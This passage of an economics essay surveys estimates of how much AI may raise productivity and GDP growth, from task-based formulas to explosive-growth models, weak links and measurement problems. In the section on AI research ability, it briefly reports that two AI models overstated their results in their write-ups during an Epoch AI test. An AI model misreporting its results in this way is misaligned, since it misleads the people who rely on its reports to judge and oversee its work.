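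The exposure figure comes from a study in which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated thousands of work tasks by how much of each a 2023 language model could do. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, which estimated how often US firms would save money by having software take over tasks such as visual inspection, at the prices of the time. The 27 percent is the average of two experiments, one in which ChatGPT helped professionals write 40 percent faster and one in which an AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve 14 percent more issues. The last input accounts for the fact that AI saves labour but doesn't reduce the cost of offices and computers.

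### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, chose inputs for Acemoglu's formula based on their own reading of the evidence and estimated a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time shows which ones account for the difference between the two estimates.

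| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Exposed share of the economy | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The change in exposure triples the result and accounts for nearly half of the gap in proportional terms, more than any other change. Profitability accounts for about a third. The change in exposure also has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that rated tasks and found 18.5 and 19.9 percent exposed, but their main estimate uses 60 percent, from a study that rated the abilities jobs require. That study does not weight tasks by their share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that exposed tasks are spread fairly evenly across the economy.

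Their profitability figure is better founded, because Acemoglu's 23 percent holds only if AI gets no cheaper for ten years. The computer vision study also projected that if costs fell by 22 percent a year, the recent rate of decline in computing costs, about half of the exposed tasks would become worth automating within a decade. If costs halved every year, about 80 percent would.

The estimated labour saving depends on which experiments are included. Acemoglu excludes a trial in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster, because the task was narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, and for customer service they use the gain after a few months, about 25 percent, instead of the initial 14 percent. The later figure makes more sense for a ten-year estimate, since workers have time to learn the tool.

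Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they take the lowest and highest value of every input. As a check, they also assume that AI will raise growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points when factories electrified in the 1920s, and US growth rose by 0.8 points in the computer boom from 1996. Those figures include everything else that sped up growth in the same years, so they are closer to upper limits than to independent confirmation. Aghion and Bunel also warn that a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. The gains would be smaller if those companies kept new competitors out.

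### The OECD and Penn Wharton estimates

OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) made the same kind of calculation industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth*. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because it includes capital deepening.

In a follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30 percent more efficient. Between 50 and 80 percent of tasks are exposed in finance, software and professional services, compared with 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. Using the history of earlier technologies, they estimate that about 30 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity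 did, and about 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. Their estimate for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points, because fewer firms there use AI and knowledge-intensive services make up a smaller part of the economy. Acemoglu multiplies the time saved by labour's share of costs, which nearly halves the gain. Filippucci and colleagues leave out this step, which raises all their estimates, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. This is reasonable if firms then use them for something else or give them up.

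The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate much closer to Acemoglu's. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula and his 23 percent but doubles the exposed share of the economy to 40 percent. Both rely on ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, who sorted tasks into five bands and gave each band a score. The band for tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent got a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, just short of his cutoff, so he left the whole band out. Arnon uses the original definition and includes it. He also gives tasks of which AI could do 90 to 99 percent a weight of 95 percent, where Acemoglu used 75. The original definitions support both changes, and putting the resulting 40 percent into Acemoglu's calculation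 would double his result to 1.3 percent over ten years.

Arnon also projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, peak at about 0.2 in 2032, and fall to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s as firms run out of new tasks to hand over to AI. AI would raise the level of TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. That is about 0.15 points of growth a year in the first ten years, 0.07 in the next twenty and less than 0.04 after that. A small contribution persists because AI increases the share of the economy made up of software and other exposed industries, where productivity already grows faster.

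| Estimate | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | *0.1* |
| Arnon, to 2035 | 0.15 | *0.2* |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, United States | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, United States and Britain | *0.3–0.9* | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, Italy and Japan | *0.1–0.5* | 0.2–0.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 | *1.0* |
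| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | *0.5–0.9* | 0.8–1.3 |

*Averages over about ten years. Figures in italics are conversions that assume 1.5 points of labour productivity for each point of TFP, the ratio once capital has fully caught up.*

The OECD's estimate is two to six times Penn Wharton's when both cover the same decade and use the same measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contrasts 0.4 to 1.3 points from the OECD with less than 0.04 points from Penn Wharton, a gap of at least ten times. That OECD figure is for labour productivity growth while firms are adopting AI, whereas the Penn Wharton figure is for TFP growth after they have finished.

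All these estimates compare an economy with AI to one without it, so they cannot be added directly to CBO's forecast. In the earlier example of fading sources of growth, the gain Penn Wharton estimates would only just make up for the shortfall after ten years.

### What newer evidence changes

The 2024 papers rely on evidence from an early stage of the technology. Their exposure ratings are based on language models as of 2023, sometimes with extra software built on top, and the experiments tested tools such as ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The 2025 estimates from the OECD and Penn Wharton reuse much of that evidence.

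Korinek and colleagues collected newer figures as a starting point for their scenarios. They measured exposure by what people already use AI for. In late 2025, tasks for which people made significant use of Anthropic's assistant Claude took up about 14 percent of working time, with time counted at half where Claude only assisted. In US Census Bureau surveys from the same period, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most of these firms used it for a few tasks and only some of the time, so the researchers assume that AI handled about 10 percent of the work in the exposed tasks by mid-2026. They also assume, based on field trials and studies of leading firms, that AI raises productivity by 35 to 57 percent wherever workers use it, which lowers the cost of that work by 26 to 36 percent.

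With labour's share of income at 60 percent, these figures imply that AI had raised US TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026. That is about 40 to 60 percent of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. The calculation is rough because the usage data cover one company's product, the 10 percent is a judgement, and nobody has measured the gain per task across the whole economy. Still, AI would have to stop spreading soon for Acemoglu's total to be right.

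The new ten-year estimate below combines the better-supported inputs. It takes exposure from Arnon, adoption from the OECD range for 2034 and cost savings from Korinek and colleagues, and keeps Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Newer evidence, low | Newer evidence, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 19.9% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of exposed work done with AI after ten years | 23% | 30% | 60% |
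| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| TFP, points a year | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

Estimates of what AI adds to labour productivity growth range from about 0.25 to 0.7 percentage points a year. The low-end figures for savings per task have hardly changed, so most of the increase in the estimates comes from wider exposure and adoption.

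Both of those inputs could still be badly wrong. The 40 percent exposure figure describes models that are several years old. If AI could help with everything that managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers do, exposure would be about 62 percent, and the high estimate would rise to 0.7 points a year of TFP. The OECD adoption figures count firms and treat each adopting firm as using AI for all its exposed tasks, which today's firms are far from doing. If AI still handled only about a third as much work as those figures suggest, as Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026, the estimates would drop to between 0.05 and 0.15 points, in line with those of Acemoglu and Penn Wharton. That assumption is pessimistic over ten years, since firms will probably come to use AI for more of their work, but the forecast now depends more on how thoroughly firms use AI than on how many have it.

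The formula can also show how fast AI would have to spread to produce a larger gain. Korinek and colleagues worked out three scenarios for the start of 2030 but did not assign probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where workers or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
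| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| TFP, points a year since 2024 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

*The annual rates are MIT Stone Center's conversions.*

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The same calculation gives 1.4 percent for mid-2026, so that share would have to grow about threefold, more than eightfold and over twentyfold, respectively, in three and a half years. The substantial scenario has roughly the same annual TFP gain as the high estimate above, but averaged over six years instead of ten.

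### What the method leaves out

The formula covers TFP but not the capital deepening that follows. AI may cause more capital deepening than ordinary technologies because servers take over work people used to do. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the capital stock in 2030 is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. At capital's 40 percent share of income, that adds about 5 percent to GDP, more than the 3.1 percent from TFP. This result depends on investors supplying the money quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume capital can grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, reasoning that companies can raise money for computing equipment around the world and install it within a year or two.

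Firms also invest in data, software and new ways of organising work, which server counts leave out. The economist Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London bases his estimate on this investment instead of on tasks. According to the abstract of a 2026 lecture, published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, AI will add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is higher than any in the recalculation above, but it assumes that investment in software and other intangibles stays roughly on its recent path.

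The formula also omits new products. If AI cuts the price of legal advice, the formula includes the savings on advice people already buy, but not the value of a cheap service to people who could never afford a lawyer. Arnon lists new products among the omissions, along with new kinds of work and changes in quality. Including quality changes could lower the estimate if AI does a task faster but worse. Some of the benefit would not help GDP exceed a forecast in any case, because most of the value people get from using a chatbot at home to plan a trip or help with homework never enters GDP.

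Faster research could matter most in the long run because it might produce a growth effect. Aghion and Bunel leave it out of their estimate of 0.68 points and consider its size and timing very uncertain. AI can propose millions of new materials, for example, but somebody still has to make and test them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing faster research in a single sentence. It argues that productivity growth could double just because more fields of research came to rely on large amounts of computing.

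Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found little effect by 2030. Research receives a set share of GDP, so if AI makes the economy 5 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 5 percent. This raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than without AI. If research spending stayed at that higher level, the stock would become about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades.

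The authors regard these figures as a likely lower bound because new discoveries do not improve AI itself in their model. The budget rule lets AI help research only by making the economy richer and research inputs cheaper, so a laboratory that used a thousand AI systems on a problem would have to pay for them out of the same share of GDP. For growth to double, firms and governments would have to spend a much larger share of income on research, or each dollar spent would have to produce far more discoveries than it does now.

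## The case for much faster growth and the case against it

The task-based estimates describe an economy in which AI makes some existing work cheaper and nothing else changes. People in the AI industry often expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that it could exceed 30 percent.

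The argument behind these numbers starts with AI learning to do most of the work that people do. Companies could then add workers by buying computers. Some of the new AI workers would do research, which would improve technology and so raise output. The extra output would pay for more computers and more research, which would raise output again.

### Workers that investment can multiply

Today, investment runs into diminishing returns because machines need people to run them. With capital's share at one third, doubling every machine and building in the country while keeping the same workers would raise output by only 26 percent. If AI could do every job, doubling the capital would also double the workforce, and output would double too. Labour drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = B × K, where B is output per unit of capital. Growth is then:

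growth = investment share × B − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use figures that roughly fit the United States: the economy invests 20 percent of its output, capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, and the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, so B, the annual output per dollar of capital, is 0.4. The formula gives growth of 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05). Replacing every worker with machines no more productive than today's would therefore not bring rapid growth. For 10 percent growth, a dollar of capital would have to produce 75 cents of output a year instead of 40, or the economy would have to invest 37.5 percent of its output. Either is conceivable, since computing keeps getting cheaper, which could keep raising B and therefore growth, and high returns attract investors.

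Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Their main reason is that AI workers would restore a link between output and population. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much, and the additional workers also contribute new ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. That stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, but a richer economy could buy more AI workers. They also argue that the AI workforce could expand very fast, and that automating many tasks within a few years would produce a burst of growth by itself. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out such an acceleration.

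Growth theory allows for this outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation and ask when it could lead to unlimited growth. As Jones and Tonetti summarise the answer, growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but bottlenecks may prevent this. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also describe explosive growth as a possible result of automating both. Moll and Imas, who think double-digit growth very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, agree that a standard textbook model can produce it.

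History offers some support for much faster growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu points out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace. But those countries were copying existing technology, while an economy at the frontier has to invent it. The past accelerations also started from almost no growth, so a rise to 2 or 3 percent a year was an enormous multiple but only 2 or 3 percentage points.

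### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to the resources spent on finding them. In the form that Jones and Tonetti use, it is:

growth of ideas = q × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

R is the amount of research, A is the stock of ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent 1−φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and 1−φ to 3, based on work by Bloom and his co-authors on declining research productivity. Research then has to grow 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing 1 percent a year.

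Suppose AI multiplies research tenfold at once, and research then goes back to growing by 3 percent a year. Annual growth in the stock of ideas jumps from 1 to 10 percent. It halves within four years, falls to about 3 percent after ten years and 2 percent after twenty, and eventually returns to 1 percent. The stock ends up a little over twice as large as it would have been. Even a huge one-time expansion of research therefore raises the level of ideas permanently but their growth rate only temporarily, although the effect is large enough to dominate a ten-year forecast.

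For growth to keep accelerating, the gains have to pay for ever more research. If output rises by 1 percent and research funding rises with it, the stock of ideas eventually grows by an extra λ/(1−φ), or a third of a percent. Those ideas make workers and machines more productive, which raises output again. The size of this second increase, as a fraction of the first, is:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_L + capital share/labour share × θ_K)

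Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in the productivity of people and machines from 1 percent more ideas. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more, and growth accelerates without limit. This formula applies when automation approaches but never reaches 100 percent of tasks.

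Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ for two cases. If machines improve as fast as they have across American private business since 1950, θ_K is 4.13 and Φ is ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. Growth could explode only in the second case.

With a value as close to 1 as 0.95, the long-run forecast is very sensitive to population growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. With the 0.14 percent population growth that CBO projects for the United States, the same formula gives less than 3 percent.

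### How much research AI can already do

AI's most striking progress has been in mathematics. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that AI had settled what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerned linear programming, which companies use to plan deliveries and production. AI found an algorithm for it whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

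These results show that AI can produce ideas that experts had missed for decades, but their effect on economic output may be small. Companies already use linear programming software that runs fast in practice, so a better theoretical guarantee may save them nothing. Mathematics also suits AI because checking a proof requires no laboratory, factory or clinical trial.

AI research matters more to the growth argument than other research does, because progress in it could speed up all the rest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 percent took no human time and staff spent the time saved on the remaining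 work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. The rapid rise in Claude's share is therefore more impressive than its level in August.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a large gap between AI models' ability to do research work and their ability to invent something new. Epoch asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

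One test can't establish what AI will be able to do in five years, and the mathematical results are evidence against any fixed limit on its originality. But in August 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the work while people still supplied much of the direction. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares this to computers, which can invert a matrix very quickly, though people still have to decide which one. If people's part of the work stays slow, it will limit how fast the whole process can go.

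### Weak links

Economists call such a limiting task a weak link. How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers and producers switch from one task to another when relative costs change. With σ at 0.5, halving the cost of a task raises its use relative to other tasks by only about 41 percent, so its share of the economy's spending falls. If paperwork became free, a hospital would do more of it but couldn't use it to replace nurses.

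Suppose tasks with an initial share s of all costs come to cost a fraction c of what they did. The cost of producing a unit of output becomes:

P = [s × c^(1−σ) + (1−s)]^(1/(1−σ))

When c falls to zero, the first term disappears if σ is below 1. The same labour and capital can then produce 1/P times as much as before, so output can rise at most by a factor of:

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

With s at 0.2 and σ at 0.5, the limit is 1.56. Eliminating a fifth of all costs and moving the freed workers and machines to the remaining tasks would raise output by 56 percent, or about 2¼ percent a year over twenty years.

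| Share of costs that becomes free | Limit with σ = 0.5 | Percent a year | Limit with σ = 0.3 | Percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 times | 2.3 | 1.38 times | 1.6 |
| 33% | 2.25 times | 4.1 | 1.78 times | 2.9 |
| 50% | 4 times | 7.2 | 2.7 times | 5.1 |
| 80% | 25 times | 17.5 | 10 times | 12.2 |
| 95% | 400 times | 34.9 | 72 times | 23.9 |

*Annual rates spread the gain over twenty years and come on top of growth from other sources.*

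As s approaches 1, the limit rises without bound. With σ at 0.5, it quadruples each time the remaining share of costs halves, so increasing automation from 90 to 95 percent multiplies output by as much as automating the first half of the economy. To lift growth from 2 to 10 percent for twenty years, AI would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that account for at least 53 percent of costs if σ is 0.5, or 65 percent if σ is 0.3.

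The formula holds total labour and capital fixed. If AI takes over only tasks done by people, and investors then add capital until its return is back to normal, the same formula applies with s as a share of labour costs instead of all costs. Labour earns two thirds of income, so 20 percent of all costs is 30 percent of labour costs. The limit rises from 1.56 to 2.04, and the higher limit corresponds to about 3.6 percent a year.

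Jones and Tonetti use a stricter version, in which the freed workers and machines do not help with the remaining tasks. The exponent becomes −σ/(1−σ), and the first limit in the table drops from 1.56 to 1.25. They calculate that making all software work free would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, because software makes up about 2 percent of the economy. Making all cognitive work free, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 18 percent with σ at 0.3. If freed resources can increase the labour and capital in the remaining tasks by half, that 18 percent becomes 78 percent. A forecast over a few years should be closer to the strict version, because displaced office workers can't quickly become electricians, though over twenty years many of them or their successors could.

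All these limits depend on σ being below 1. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, partly because one recent study put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. At 1 or above, there is no limit, because producers can use ever less of the scarce task for each unit of output. The elasticity is probably higher over decades than over a few years, since firms have time to redesign products around whatever is cheap.

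### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that industries with little productivity growth, such as live music and education, take up a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, but their wages have to keep up with those of factory workers, who now produce far more. As productivity rises elsewhere, the slow industries hold back overall growth more.

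Suppose AI makes half the economy 20 percent more productive every year while the other half does not improve. With σ at 0.5, output grows by 9.3 percent in the first year, when each half accounts for half of spending. After ten years, the improving half makes up only 29 percent of spending, and growth has slowed to 5.2 percent. Growth is 2.5 percent after twenty years and 1.1 percent after thirty, even though the improving half still becomes 20 percent more productive every year. *On not feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a reviewer who makes the same point about an earlier report on explosive growth. The reviewer argues that if productivity doubles every year in one product and does not change in another, overall growth eventually falls to zero.

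Automation has been essential to American economic growth since 1950 but has not accelerated it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They also estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

These estimates are fragile because they rely on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a step they call "heroic". They infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum would be only 0.1 points. The same gap determines θ_K, which in turn determines whether growth explodes.

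Their simulations of the future also differ widely. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the faster growth. If all machines improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. The simulation's dates are too early, because it starts in 2020 and US growth since then has been much closer to 2 percent than to 4. But in the model, growth could still take about two decades to go from 4 to 10 percent, even with all machines improving as computers have.

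Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a response to a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. This response disputes how fast s will approach 1, not the formula itself. Weak links should also shrink because, when everything else becomes cheap, the scarce tasks command high prices, so inventors gain more from automating them than from improving anything else. The past seventy years are poor evidence about a technology that might automate the remaining fifth of tasks within ten years.

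Partial automation can still produce very fast growth for a while. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent automation. With σ at 0.5, making 30 percent of people's work free can at most double output, even after capital has fully adjusted. Growth of 20 percent a year instead of 2 percent would use up that gain in less than five years. To sustain that growth, AI would have to keep automating new tasks, including physical ones.

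### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios from Anthropic's research institute combine weak links with assumptions about how fast AI spreads. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. The three scenarios differ in the adoption and cost savings assumed in their TFP estimates, and in how far AI replaces workers. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its tasks without a worker, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. In the substantial one, AI does three quarters of its tasks alone, and one new task appears for every four it takes over. In the extreme one, AI does 90 percent alone and no new tasks appear.

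| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Growth in the stock of ideas | 1.67% | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
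| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits with little help from research. Nearly all of it comes from handing tasks to AI and building the capital to run it. Because this growth depends on rapid automation, it can't last indefinitely. If AI eventually made all cognitive work free and capital adjusted fully, output could rise to about seven times what it would have been without AI (0.376^−2). An economy that kept growing at the 2030 rate would reach that limit in a little over twelve years. To keep growing that fast, it would then need robots or some other way to automate physical work, which the model leaves out.

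The faster scenarios also require enormous investment. In the extreme one, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the increase equals roughly two years of GDP. Almost all of it has to be added between mid-2026 and 2030, which would take more than half of a normal year's GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP a year. Even with the money, contractors would still have to find the chips, power and construction workers. Growth of 5 percent in 2030 would therefore require an investment boom large enough to see well beforehand.

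The extreme scenario may also understate disruption. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, but the model omits the further job losses that would occur as unemployed people spend less, as well as financial crises and other catastrophes. The scenario could understate growth too, because research in the model does not improve AI itself. Its double-digit growth follows from its assumptions, so it is not evidence that they are correct.

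### Moll and Imas's middle position

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider 4 to 5 percent growth a much more reasonable baseline than 10 percent for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. In August, Moll bet money that growth would stay below 15 percent every year through 2033, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

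One suggestion is to decide how rich a country might be in fifteen years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent a year, and at that rate the country would be a hundred times as rich after thirty years. The exercise makes double-digit growth feel implausible, but it can't show that it is impossible, since a British economist in 1750 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe. The exercise is more useful as a check on people who quote a growth rate without working out what it implies.

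According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting towards personal care, land and other things that it can't supply.
- Somebody can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
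- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side. The third becomes harder to meet as AI replaces more workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher, so nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. They would have to spend or invest it for firms to keep expanding.

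Requiring all five conditions makes rapid growth look less likely than it may be, partly because the conditions are not independent. AI that could automate most jobs quickly could probably automate much research as well. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The fifth condition also isn't necessary for a short burst of growth, as the extreme scenario shows, but it is necessary for growth to stay in double digits after the easiest tasks have been automated.

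On the other side, Erdil and Besiroglu's three mechanisms and Epoch's model support much higher growth, provided that AI can do physical as well as cognitive work. Asterisk's Substack essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may disagree more because of their starting beliefs than because of their beliefs about AI. This fits the views of Moll and Imas, who agree with the technologists about AI's abilities but not about growth.

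Yet even their baseline is far above official forecasts. Fifteen years of growth at 4 to 5 percent would leave GDP 38 to 59 percent higher than growth at 1.8 percent, CBO's rate for the early 2030s. That would be a greater departure from the forecast than computers or electricity produced, although it can look like a sceptical position in the debate over 10 percent growth.

### Bottlenecks and mismeasurement

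GDP can also grow slowly because statisticians miss part of what AI produces. Suppose an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $100 billion on legal services. AI cuts their price by 90 percent, and people buy three times as many. They now spend $30 billion on legal services and the remaining $70 billion on other things, which the freed lawyers help produce and whose prices have not changed.

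Total spending is still $1,000 billion. If statisticians record the fall in price, real GDP rises by about 18 percent. US statisticians would get this figure by averaging growth measured at the old prices (27 percent) with growth measured at the new ones (10 percent). If they treat the AI service as a new product, with no earlier price to compare it with, they may miss the fall, and real GDP will then appear not to have grown.

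A weak link would slow growth even with perfect statistics. In the example, growth looks lower at the new prices because legal services have become so cheap that buyers place little value on one more contract or letter. It is correct to give legal services a small weight, because people who have all the legal advice they want would rather have more housing or medical care. Counting every AI-written document at its old price would greatly exaggerate how much better off people are.

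Different data would support each explanation. If weak links are holding growth back, prices and spending should rise in the occupations that AI can't do, as wages do outside cognitive work in Anthropic's scenarios. If statisticians are missing the gains, direct counts of what people receive, such as contracts reviewed or patients diagnosed, should rise much faster than the recorded output of those industries. Both could happen at once. But unmeasured gains are of limited help to a government that plans its budget on a GDP forecast, because it taxes the money people earn and spend.

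## Why a change in trend growth is recognised late

If AI raised productivity growth tomorrow, forecasters would need years to confirm it. Each year's productivity figure combines trend growth with temporary movements, and a forecaster sees only the sum. Output per hour usually falls in a recession and jumps early in a recovery, even if technology has not changed. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Kahn and Rich calculated that quarterly productivity growth in US nonfarm business had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of nearly 4 percentage points at annual rates. They found that growth had been above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters since 1947.

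Annual figures are steadier, but still too variable to reveal a change in trend quickly. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) point out in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* that the standard deviation of annual figures is roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as large as the changes in trend in the early 1970s and mid-1990s.

### Updating the estimate

Edge and colleagues describe the forecaster's problem with two equations:

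observed growth = trend growth + noise

trend growth = last year's trend growth + change in trend

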